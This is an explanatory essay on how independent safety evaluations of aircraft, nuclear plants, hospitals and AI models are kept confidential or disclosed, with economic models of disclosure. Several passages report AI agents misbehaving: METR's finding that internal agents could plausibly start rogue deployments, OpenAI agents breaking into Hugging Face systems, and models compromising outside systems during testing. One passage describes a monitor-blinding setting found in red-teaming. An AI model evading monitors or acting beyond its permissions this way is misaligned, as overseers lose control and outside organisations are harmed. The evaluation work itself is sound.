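# Confidentiality and Disclosure of Independent Safety Evaluations of Software and AI Systems

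## What an independent evaluation report contains and who sees it

In an independent safety evaluation, an organisation (the evaluator) examines a product or system built by another company (the developer, or the manufacturer if the product is a machine). Regulators, laboratories, auditors and research institutes evaluate aircraft, voting machines, medical products, security software and, more recently, AI models. At the end of the evaluation, the evaluator writes a report, and someone has to decide who may read it.

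After two crashes killed 346 people aboard Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration withheld or redacted most of the documents it had relied on in returning the plane to service. A federal appeals court upheld the agency's decision in *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. Federal Aviation Administration* (Tatel, 2023). In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside evaluators of their AI systems could publish, according to unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its talks.

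Boeing and the AI companies both worried that rivals would learn from the documents. They want to protect trade secrets, the legal term for information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret.

### Testing, auditing and certification

Testing means running a system and recording what it does. Researchers typically test an AI model by giving it a series of questions or scenarios and analysing its responses (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Some tests measure what the model can do, for instance in hacking or biology, and others check for bad behaviour such as lying.

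An auditor also examines the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define frontier AI auditing as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. They use "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best in existence. They grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they regard as the peak of current practice in AI, the auditor still relies heavily on what the company chooses to provide. At the highest, which is not yet feasible, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

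In certification, a regulator or other authorised body decides that a system meets a named standard and issues a certificate that publicly states this. The reasoning behind the decision can stay private. The FAA publishes some of the methods a manufacturer may use to show that an aircraft complies with its rules, but Boeing developed its own methods for the 737 MAX, and the agency withheld these along with other material. The public could therefore read the rules and the FAA's decision, but not the argument that the aircraft complied.

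Developers also hire outsiders for work that has little to do with informing the public. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes evaluators who check a developer's own tests, evaluators who apply their own methods, and specialists who supply expertise the developer lacks. For example, a biologist who designs a test for a company short of biologists works more like a contractor than an inspector. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a November 2026 announcement in which OpenAI named its own researchers as the primary audience for assessments by Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Goodfire will also publish some findings.

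### One evaluation from start to finish

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a useful example because METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, disclosed a good deal about how it was written. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot. METR wanted to know whether AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

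According to its *Featured Research* page, METR does not accept payment for risk assessments, but companies do give it access and tokens, the units in which developers meter model use. Most people expect the company being audited to pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to urgently explore other ways of funding their work, because relying on a client's fees makes an auditor dependent on that client.

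Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model produces as it works through a problem). The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the companies provided some of this information by answering a detailed questionnaire that METR designed.

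METR tested the models itself and added evidence from a separate exercise at Anthropic, in which a METR staff member had spent three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring agents. That exercise was an embedded assessment, an evaluation in which outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. It revealed a flaw that would have been hard to see from outside. Changing a single software setting made the system mislabel an agent's activity, and the monitors then skipped that activity.

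METR next wrote a private report for each company, which only that company received. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date, to notify them rather than to ask for consent, and made minor edits in response to their comments. The report came out on May 19, 2026, about nine weeks after the assessment window closed. Its main conclusion was that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

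The companies and METR divided control over release. The companies had a contractual approval right, so particular facts could not be published without their consent. METR had editorial control, which let it decide the findings, wording and emphasis. An exit clause also let any of the four companies withdraw silently, for any reason, before approving the use of its information, and so prevent publication of what METR found about it.

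METR acknowledges that this arrangement affected its judgement. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It still stands by its conclusions. An organisation has little reason to invent such admissions, so they are decent evidence that a developer can influence a report even without the right to approve its text.

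### The parts of a report

A full report describes an evaluation's scope, methods, evidence, findings and limits. These parts carry quite different risks if published, but people tend to argue about whether the report as a whole should be public.

| Part | Whom publication could harm | Whom secrecy could harm |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: the systems, versions and questions covered | The developer, if the scope reveals an unreleased product | Readers who mistake a narrow test for a general clearance |
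| Methods: how the evaluator worked and with what access | Later evaluators, if developers tune products to pass | Researchers who want to check or repeat the work |
| Design details: how the product works | The developer, whose rivals save the cost of their own research | Engineers who want to know whether the tests suited the design |
| Test items: the exact questions or inputs | Later evaluators, if developers prepare for those items; the public, if the items contain hazardous knowledge | Researchers who doubt that the items measure the right thing |
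| Findings | The developer, through lost sales or lawsuits | Users, buyers and bystanders |
| Unfixed flaws | Users, if attackers read the report first | Users who could have protected themselves |
| Limits: what the evaluator could not establish | The developer and the evaluator, who both look less convincing | Anyone who relies on the conclusion |
| Recommendations | The developer, if it ignores the advice and an accident follows | People who want to know whether anyone acted |

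Documents other than the design itself can also reveal design details. In the 737 MAX case, a Boeing paralegal declared that even tables of contents gave a "roadmap" to how the company showed compliance. The FAA withheld in full two documents containing its own comments, saying they would reveal Boeing's technical data. Judge Tatel accepted this on the evidence, but noted that agencies can often release at least part of such comments. An evaluator who wants to publish would do well to write findings that make sense without the design details.

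Disclosing methods and test items poses a different problem, because the details that let outsiders check an evaluation can also help developers game it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an outsider may need everything from the exact prompts to the scoring rules to repeat an AI evaluation. Brundage and colleagues want procedures to be reproducible wherever feasible, but they also want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming. An evaluator can partly meet both aims by publishing the method and withholding the specific questions, though outsiders can then repeat only part of the work.

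Publishing an unfixed flaw and keeping it secret both put the same people at risk. A description of the setting that blinded Anthropic's monitors would have been dangerous before the flaw was fixed, because a misbehaving agent or a human attacker could have used it. Once a developer fixes a flaw like this, most of the danger is gone and the description can help other companies.

The account of an evaluation's limits is the part of the report with the least reason to be kept confidential. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they could not query the model involved or access the infrastructure data directly. They also had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. Charnock and colleagues cite these limits from the published report. Without them,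 readers would put far too much weight on its conclusions. Even a well-resourced test supports only narrow conclusions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results are meaningful outside the specific test settings, and Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

### Four reasons for withholding

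Developers withhold information because it has commercial value, would help attackers, could create legal liability, or makes them look bad. These reasons often overlap. In an example from Charnock and colleagues, an evaluator discovers that a company's monitoring system failed to detect unauthorised activity by AI agents, although the company had publicly vouched for the system. The company could object to publication on all four grounds.

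Its commercial objection is that the passage describes how the monitoring works. Boeing made a similar claim when it argued that disclosure would give competitors its "ideas, design details, certification methods, and testing processes". Even if such a claim is sound, it may justify very little redaction, since the evaluator could report the failure without describing the mechanism.

The security objection to publishing the passage is that it shows an attacker how to evade the monitors. This objection is strong when the flaw is discovered but much weaker after it is repaired, so it usually supports delaying publication. Hazardous knowledge is an exception, because instructions for making a weapon remain dangerous after a software update.

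A written evaluation can expose a company to legal risk even if it is never published. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a security consultant prepared a forensic report, and a federal court ordered the bank to hand it over. A confidentiality agreement therefore does not guarantee that a company can withhold a report when a court orders its release. A company that fears lawsuits may prefer that the evaluator write less down, which would make even the private report less informative.

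Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed that developers could redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not redact a finding because it is unfavourable. Charnock and colleagues recommend a similar contractual right to remove only specified kinds of information. A company with an embarrassing finding has a strong incentive to call it commercially sensitive, and sometimes it will be correct. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what AI companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what a reader needs to judge a model's risk. One check is to ask whether the company would have withheld the same kind of detail if the finding had been favourable.

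### The case for secrecy and the case for disclosure

Where evaluation is voluntary, developers can refuse it. Those that let evaluators in take on legal and reputational risks that others avoid, and Charnock and colleagues, who favour detailed publication, concede that this could reduce both the number of willing developers and the depth of access they allow. Confidentiality makes taking part less risky. It protects a company's investment in methods that rivals could otherwise copy, and it keeps unfixed weaknesses from attackers. It may also make staff more candid, because an engineer has more reason to mention a worry she has not taken to management if she does not expect to see it in print. Most readers could also do little with the raw evidence. Brundage and colleagues argue that many safety details are legitimately confidential and need expert interpretation, and that other industries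 already rely on auditors who study private information and publish conclusions that outsiders can trust. On this view, the public benefits more from a good auditor with full access than from the release of many documents.

One argument for publishing the evidence is that readers can then check the evaluator's work instead of trusting its independence. An evaluator who needs a developer's goodwill for the next engagement has a reason to go easy on that developer, and METR's account shows that even a group that takes no fee can feel this pull. People who bear a risk also have a claim to know about it. Boeing deceived the FAA about MCAS, the flight-control software that contributed to the 737 MAX crashes, and as a result pilots' manuals and training materials did not mention it. Publishing the original certification file might not have exposed the deception, since the regulator did not have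 the truth either. A public finding also puts pressure on a company to fix the fault, especially if the company must publish a response. Finally, a detailed account of one developer's failure helps others check for the same problem. By August 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and, according to press reports, Meta had all reached the internet during internal testing and compromised other organisations' systems.

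### Levels of disclosure

Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of public disclosure. At the lowest, the developer receives the findings, but the public is not told that an evaluation took place. At the next level, the evaluator publishes a statement that a review occurred, giving the developer's name, the purpose and the dates. Such a statement can mislead readers, who may assume from it that the evaluator found no problems.

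A public summary gives the scope, the main findings, the access the evaluator had, the main limitations and the recommendations, with little or no supporting evidence. A detailed report adds the methods, the specific findings, the evidence and reasoning behind them, and the questions that remain open. Readers need the detailed report to judge whether the evaluator's conclusions follow from the evidence. A certificate gives a verdict, unlike a bare statement that an evaluation took place, but it need not include the limitations that a good summary would.

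Apollo Research, an evaluator, signed an agreement with OpenAI in November 2026. According to the terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo will publish its methods, conclusions and limitations, but OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions. Depending on how often OpenAI requests redactions, readers could get something close to a detailed report or something close to a summary.

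In a split report, the evaluator or developer publishes one version and keeps a more detailed one confidential. Brundage and colleagues recommend this for AI audits, with the full text going to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and a summarised or redacted version to everyone else. Charnock and colleagues ask for more disclosure, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They also discuss an exit clause under which a developer could block the findings but the purpose and dates of the engagement would still become public. In METR's pilot, by contrast, a company could withdraw without any announcement.

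## What readers can infer when a developer may withhold the report

If a company silently withdraws from an evaluation, as METR's pilot allowed, outsiders cannot distinguish it from a company that was never evaluated. How suspicious they should be of a company's silence depends on what they know about which companies have reports. Since the late 1970s, economists have studied a general version of this problem, in which a seller knows how good a product is and buyers do not.

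### The unravelling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and can be vague about the number, but cannot lie. If the seller says that a box holds at least six, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, buyers assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by disclosing the exact number.

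When there are many sellers, the seller of the best product discloses its quality to stand out. Buyers then think less of the sellers who stay silent, so the second-best seller also discloses, and this continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain from disclosing. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for safety evaluations, developers with good reports would publish them, readers could assume that a silent developer had a bad one, and nobody would need a law requiring publication. Grossman drew this conclusion about disclosure laws for cases where disclosure is free, but he wanted readers to treat it with "extreme caution" because the argument fails once disclosure is costly.

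Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gets the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes that any concealed data are very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Milgrom acknowledges that this demands a lot of the buyer, who must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests studying a salesman whose amount of data the buyer cannot verify, but does not explore that case.

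In one model of selling, a buyer can absorb only some of the salesman's data. The salesman reports his most favourable results, and the buyer assumes that the unreported results are no better than the worst one reported. Readers of a short public summary are in much the same position if the developer chooses which results go into it.

### Where the argument fails

Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of this research, list eight assumptions behind unravelling and note that many markets do not satisfy them. A safety evaluation that a developer may withhold can violate all of the following:

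- Buyers know that the seller has the information. Anyone selling apples can count them, but readers often have no idea whether an evaluator has examined a system.
- Disclosure is free. Publishing a report can give away trade secrets, expose unfixed flaws or invite lawsuits. When disclosure has a cost, only sellers above some threshold of quality disclose, so a silent developer may have a mediocre report and not a terrible one.
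- Buyers can check what the seller discloses. They can weigh a diamond, but Grossman points out that they cannot easily verify a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world". A bare statement that a model is safe has the same weakness.
- Quality has a single dimension. An AI model can do well on tests of hacking and badly on tests of deception, and a developer can publish only the hacking results.
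- Buyers notice that information is missing and draw the right conclusion. Dranove and Jin suggest that patients may go on believing their own hospital is above average when it discloses nothing.
- Buyers know how good the products in a market generally are. If they do not, disclosure can lower their opinion of a whole industry. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why all cigarette manufacturers are reluctant to disclose long-term harm, even if some cigarettes are less harmful than others.

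Secret evaluations most directly violate the assumption that buyers know which sellers have information. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Dye asks why company managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, which would move the share price without helping competitors. Dye's answer, as Asseyer and Weksler (2024) summarise it in *Certification Design with Common Values*, is that some sellers have no information, so a seller with bad news can stay silent and pass for one of them. Unravelling then stops partway, because buyers can't be sure that silence means bad news.

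### A worked example

In an invented example, 70% of systems are sound. Evaluations give an adverse finding for 90% of unsound systems and 10% of sound ones. Evaluators test half of all systems, chosen regardless of quality. Developers publish every clean report and withhold every adverse one.

Out of 1,000 systems, evaluators test 500, of which 350 are sound and 150 are unsound. They write 330 clean reports, 315 of them about sound systems, and 170 adverse reports, 35 of them about sound systems. A reader who sees no report can use Bayes' rule, which weighs each explanation by how likely it makes the evidence. A sound system has no public report 55% of the time: half of sound systems go untested, and a tenth of the other half receive an adverse finding. For an unsound system the figure is 95%. The chance that a silent developer's system is sound is therefore

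$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.55 \times 0.70}{0.55 \times 0.70 + 0.95 \times 0.30} \approx 0.57$$

The same method gives the other results.

| What readers know | Sound systems | Unsound systems | Chance that the system is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer published a clean report | 315 | 15 | 95% |
| There is no report, and they cannot tell whether a test took place | 385 | 285 | 57% |
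| There is no report, but a test took place | 35 | 135 | 21% |
| There is no report because no test took place | 350 | 150 | 70% |

A developer that withholds an adverse report benefits greatly, because readers think its system is 57% likely to be sound when the figure should be 21%. Part of the harm falls on developers whose systems nobody tested, because readers who suspect a hidden report give those systems a 57% chance of being sound instead of 70%. These developers would like to prove that they have nothing to hide, but it is hard to prove that no report exists.

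Readers can therefore learn a great deal from the disclosure that an evaluation took place, even if it reveals nothing about a product's design. This disclosure can also change what developers do. In Dye's later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, firms withhold less information as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has received any. This is a good argument against contracts that let a developer withdraw from an evaluation without anyone announcing the withdrawal.

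The announcement matters most when testing is common. If evaluators tested only 10% of systems, a silent developer's system would still have a 68% chance of being sound, because most silent developers would have no report to withhold. If they tested 90%, the chance would be 33%.

The 21% figure also assumes that developers publish all their clean reports. If they instead routinely keep half of those reports confidential, perhaps because their lawyers insist on it, readers who know that a test took place but see no report should put the chance of soundness at 57%, the same as when they could not tell who was tested. Announcing evaluations would achieve much less in an industry with this habit. Even if developers publish every clean report, about a fifth of the withheld reports concern sound systems, so announcing an evaluation without publishing the report would make some good products look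 bad. The developer of such a product could publish the adverse report along with its reply.

Disclosure rules may discourage testing. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite 1985) finds that a seller will forgo testing and disclosure only if disclosure is mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary, a seller who has not tested cannot easily show that it isn't hiding bad results, so buyers' suspicion pushes it to test and publish. When disclosure is mandatory, silence means that the seller has no results, and buyers treat the product as average. A seller who fears bad results may therefore prefer not to test. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose the findings. A duty to announce AI evaluations could have the same effect if developers were free to refuse evaluation.

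### Why a certifier may reveal very little

The evaluator may also gain from withholding information from readers. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies a certifier that learns a seller's quality and then chooses what to tell buyers. Under certain conditions, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

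A simple case shows why. Suppose that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. Each seller knows its own quality. The certifier commits to a disclosure rule and a single fee, and testing costs it nothing.

In the first case, the certifier reveals each product's exact quality for a fee *P*. Better sellers buy the test and worse ones do not. A seller at the boundary, with quality *t*, gets *t* − *P* with the test. Without the test, the seller gets *t*/2, the average quality of untested products. These are equal when *t* = 2*P*, so a fraction 1 − 2*P* of sellers buy the test and the certifier earns *P*(1 − 2*P*) per seller in the market. The certifier earns the most with a fee of 1/4, which half the sellers pay, giving it 1/8 per seller in the market.

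The certifier could instead reveal only that a seller came to be certified. If every seller gets certified, the average certified product has quality 1/2, and buyers pay 1/2 for it. If buyers also assume that any seller without a certificate has quality 0, a seller who refuses gets nothing. Every seller, including one with a quality of 0.9, is then willing to pay up to 1/2 just to avoid looking like the worst. The certifier earns about four times as much as it did by revealing everything, and buyers learn nothing about which products are better.

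This result depends heavily on the assumptions that sellers already know their quality, that quality is fixed, that there is only one certifier, and that buyers assume the lowest quality from any seller without a certificate. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) notes that when producers can choose how good to make their product, the certifier has to reveal information to give them a reason to improve it. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) finds that a certifier raises quality in this situation, though not to the level that buyers would get with full information.

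Competition between certifiers can lead to full revelation in Lizzeri's model. In the simple case, a rival could offer a seller of quality 0.9 an exact test for a fee of 0.3, leaving the seller with 0.6 instead of almost nothing. As good sellers left, the average quality behind the uninformative certificate would fall. But competition also lets sellers shop around for a favourable rating. Dranove and Jin report that if sellers disclose only the ratings they like, the published ratings will be biased even when each certifier is accurate on average.

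Frontier AI evaluation does not much resemble Lizzeri's monopoly, since evaluators depend on developers for access and some, like METR, charge no fee. Asseyer and Weksler's model is closer in one respect, because the seller does not know the quality in advance and can hide the result after seeing it. The right to conceal bad results makes the test more valuable to sellers, and the certifier can charge for that added value. Asseyer and Weksler find that a profit-maximising certifier sets its fee so that only some sellers buy the test. Because buyers cannot tell who bought it, they cannot distinguish a seller that hid a bad result from one that was never tested.

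Coarse certificates can also serve buyers well. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, observe that certifiers that award pass/fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratories, typically keep the exact test results confidential. They find that even a certifier that wants to inform the public as fully as possible may do better with coarse grades, because more sellers will take part. Figures from Asseyer and Weksler suggest the same pattern. Energy Star, a simple US label for energy efficiency, covers 96% of the American dishwasher market, whereas only about half of US municipal bonds carry a credit rating, which is much more precise. This supports publishing a verdict and keeping the details private, but only if the extra participation makes up for the information readers lose.

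### Auditors in Gujarat

These models mostly assume that published results are true. But pollution audits were often false in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year field experiment that tested what would happen if plants lost this control.

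The researchers randomly assigned about half of the 473 plants in the experiment to the treatment group. These plants received randomly assigned auditors, who earned a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff repeated some of the auditors' readings to check them, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. The remaining plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

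Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. Auditors in the treatment group were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

The experiment tested payment, assignment and back-checks, but not publication. It is strong evidence that evaluators' incentives affect what they write, and that fixing those incentives can improve a report even when only a regulator reads it. Publishing the old audits would have given more people false numbers. Because the researchers made several changes together, the overall result doesn't show how much each one contributed.

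The economists Stahl and Strausz (2017) argue in *Certification and Market Transparency* that markets are more transparent when sellers buy certification than when buyers do, because buyers learn something even when a seller goes without it. But this arrangement can fail badly, as it did in Gujarat, when the seller also picks the certifier and nobody checks the work.

Back-checks would be harder to run on AI evaluations. A second inspector can measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument and should get roughly the same reading. But two competent evaluators could reach different conclusions about the same AI model because they used different prompts or had different access.

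### Restaurant grades and hospital report cards

Restaurant hygiene grades offer more direct evidence about publication. In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced letter grades that restaurants displayed to customers after inspections. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared Los Angeles with the rest of California before and after the change. Inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%. The study became a standard example of disclosure improving public health.

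*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined the result using more complete illness data. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before grading began, so illness was bound to fall afterwards. Illness fell in the same way in other southern counties that had not changed their grading. The claim that grades kept people out of hospital is therefore doubtful. The higher inspection scores are also weaker evidence of cleaner kitchens, since inspectors may become more lenient when a poor grade will drive away customers.

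Published results can also lead organisations to improve their scores in harmful ways. Dranove and Jin discuss report cards on hospitals' patient outcomes, such as death rates, which may have encouraged hospitals and doctors to avoid the sickest patients. Avoiding these patients improves the results without improving care. The review also describes a model in which sellers who must disclose one aspect of quality invest in it and neglect the others. An AI developer that knows which test results will become public has a similar incentive to improve those first.

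## Whether confidentiality buys access and candour

Publication can also change how much an evaluator finds out. Safety bodies in nuclear power and hospital care have argued that people will hide problems from them if outsiders can read the results. On this view, publishing a report makes it more costly to admit faults, so firms admit fewer of them or refuse entry, and safety suffers because nobody repairs what nobody reports. Each step should leave evidence:

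- If publication makes candour costly, firms should lose customers or face lawsuits over faults that they themselves pointed out to an evaluator.
- If firms respond by hiding faults, evaluators should hear about fewer problems once their reports become public, even at sites that are no safer than before.
- If firms respond by refusing entry, fewer should take part.
- If safety suffers, accidents should become more common than at similar firms whose reports stay private.

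Hidden faults are the hardest to observe, because reported problems fall whether firms fix them or stop mentioning them. A second, independent inspection of the same sites can help show which has happened.

Publishing evaluations might improve safety even if it reduced candour, because safety also depends on how many of the known faults a firm repairs. In an invented example, an evaluator working in confidence finds 80% of a plant's serious faults and the operator repairs 60% of those, so 48% of the faults are fixed. If publication cut the share found to 60% but embarrassed the operator into repairing 90% of those found, 54% would be fixed. A confidential system therefore needs some other way to make firms act on what the evaluator finds, and the US nuclear industry has an unusually elaborate one.

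### Nuclear power plants

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission recommended that the industry "set and police its own standards of excellence", and that year the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit funded mainly by members' dues. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), every organisation with legal authority to operate a US commercial nuclear plant had belonged to it continuously.

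INPO describes its evaluations in the part it wrote of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in May 2026. Each plant hosts a major visit about every two years. Full peer reviews have typically used 18 to 25 experts, and a smaller team, sized according to the plant's record, visits midway between them. Both kinds of team include staff from the industry. They examine areas such as maintenance and radiation protection, and watch operating crews handle simulated emergencies. INPO's standards often exceed federal requirements.

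The team then rates the plant from 1 to 5 and tells the utility's chief executive the result at an exit meeting. INPO defines a 5 as performance at which the safety margin is "substantially reduced", and as of 2007 it had not given one for over a decade. Teams often also raise more intuitive worries at this meeting, which can alert a utility to a problem before it affects performance.

The utility may not circulate the report outside the company, and members are supposed to keep INPO documents out of litigation. The public normally sees neither the report nor the rating, but the NRC (2020) released records that include evaluations of the Hatch, Browns Ferry and Oconee plants from the early 1980s.

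Three groups nevertheless put pressure on a plant with a poor report:

- Other utilities. INPO presents chief executives with a ranking of plants from best to worst in a closed session every year, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, an article in the trade press. If a utility does not respond to INPO's concerns, INPO can go to its board and finally suspend its membership.
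- An insurer. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own, reads the reports for problems that could affect whether it will insure a plant. INPO wrote in 2007 that it had never needed to suspend a member, but that suspension would limit the utility's ability to get insurance.
- The regulator. The NRC stations its own inspectors at the plants. If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the utility has not reported it, INPO must make sure that the NRC finds out.

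The utilities also have a financial reason to care about each other's safety. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, operators of large reactors must all contribute to compensation if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's liability insurance covers.

GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, describes an unusual form of access. NRC procedures required resident inspectors to read each INPO evaluation and check that the plant had reported any significant safety issue in it, but the inspectors could not keep a copy or use the evaluation as a basis for regulatory action. The utility could therefore speak fairly freely to INPO, but could not hide a serious violation from the government.

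INPO officials told GAO that wider distribution would make utilities less cooperative and their staff less open. They also said that INPO's reports list where a plant falls short of excellence, and that a utility that had to defend such a list in public might aim for the legal minimum instead. This is a good argument for keeping reports confidential when an adviser sets very high standards, but it is weaker when an inspector checks compliance with the law. INPO also had an interest in confidentiality, and GAO did not test its prediction.

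### What the nuclear record can establish

US nuclear plants performed much better after years under this system. INPO reported in 2007 that the typical plant in the early 1980s had produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, median output was above 91% and most plants had no such shutdowns in a year. Workers' collective radiation dose and industrial accident rates had each fallen by a factor of seven.

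INPO probably deserves some of the credit. Rees's *Hostages of each other* drew on well over a hundred interviews and portrayed the institute as a powerful force for change. But every US operator joined, so there are no similar plants outside the programme for comparison, and the NRC was regulating the same plants throughout. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report by NEI, the industry's trade association, credits INPO along with the utilities' safety culture, the NRC and its shift towards risk-based regulation. Even if researchers could isolate INPO's effect, they would still need to separate the effect of its confidentiality from that of its peer pressure, expertise and high standards.

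The system also missed leaks that had badly corroded the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio before workers found the damage in March 2002. GAO called this the most serious safety issue in the industry since Three Mile Island. According to the NRC, the plant, the industry and the NRC itself had not adequately reviewed relevant experience at other plants. Sharing such experience was one of INPO's main jobs, so the failure counts against the programme, but the NRC, a public regulator with access to the plant, failed too.

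Private evaluations can also displace public ones. GAO found that in 1982 the NRC cut one type of team inspection from ten in 1981 to about three to six a year because INPO was doing similar work. Over about two years around 1990, the NRC also decided against issuing about 12 public safety notices because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One would have described improperly set relief valves at three plants. The loss was modest, because the NRC issued about 180 other notices over the same period and the public could still read the plants' own reports of individual events. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices whether or not INPO had covered the same problem.

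### Hospital accreditation

American hospitals must meet federal health and safety standards to receive payment from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. A hospital can undergo a state agency inspection or hire an approved private accreditor instead, according to *Deemed Providers Beware*, a note by the law firm Baker Donelson. ProPublica's *Accreditors Can Keep Their Hospital Inspection Reports Secret, Feds Decide* reported that private accreditors directly oversaw nearly nine in ten hospitals in 2017.

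Section 1865(b) of the Social Security Act bars the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) from disclosing accreditors' inspection reports, with exceptions such as reports connected to enforcement action. In April 2017 CMS proposed that the accreditors publish the reports themselves. They would have had to post each report within 90 days of making it available to the hospital, along with the hospital's plan for correcting the problems (Healthcare Facilities Today, *CMS drops proposal to make survey reports public*, 2017). CMS pointed out that it already published such information for certain providers (AAPC, *CMS Wants Accrediting Bodies to Make Survey Results Public*).

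Consumer groups and business alliances supported the proposal because patients could use the reports to choose a hospital. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, wanted CMS to adopt it as soon as possible. The accreditors opposed it. The Joint Commission, the best-known of them, predicted "increased patient harm and lower quality". Another, the Center for Improvement in Healthcare Quality, expected hospitals to return to "hiding" problems from accreditors instead of working with them. ACHC's *CMS Proposed Rule Could Impede Transparency* (2017) objected instead that the published data could be confusing and inconsistent, which is a reason to standardise the reports but is unrelated to candour.

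The Joint Commission also warned that more facilities might go without accreditation, as Dark Daily (2017) reported. In many industries this would mean less inspection, but a hospital that gave up accreditation would have to face a state inspector if it still wanted Medicare payments. The more realistic worry is that state agencies might struggle with the extra work.

CMS withdrew the proposal in August 2017, explaining that requiring accreditors to publish might look like an attempt to get around the law that restricted CMS itself. The accreditors got the outcome they wanted, but since the proposal never took effect, their claim about hospitals' candour was not tested.

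Better evidence on how well the confidential system worked comes from CMS, which has state inspectors check a sample of accredited facilities every year. In the 2015 fiscal year, accreditors often missed serious deficiencies that state inspectors found soon afterwards. The accreditors would probably have missed fewer if confidentiality had made hospitals as open as they suggested. But publishing the findings would not necessarily have fixed this, because hospitals choose and pay their accreditors, much as plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors, and a lenient accreditor could become even more lenient if its findings were public.

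Accreditors also put little visible pressure on hospitals to improve. ProPublica found that more than 99% of the 4,010 hospitals on the Joint Commission's website had full accreditation, and that only eight were on track to lose it. One of the few explanations on the site was that a hospital had a condition that posed an unspecified threat to patients or others. Hospital accreditation thus had much of INPO's secrecy, but accreditors rarely revoked accreditation.

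### Pilots' reports of their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided a similar accident on the same approach weeks before. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The FAA set up a national reporting programme in 1975 and soon arranged for NASA to collect the reports, because pilots had less to fear from an agency that could not punish them.

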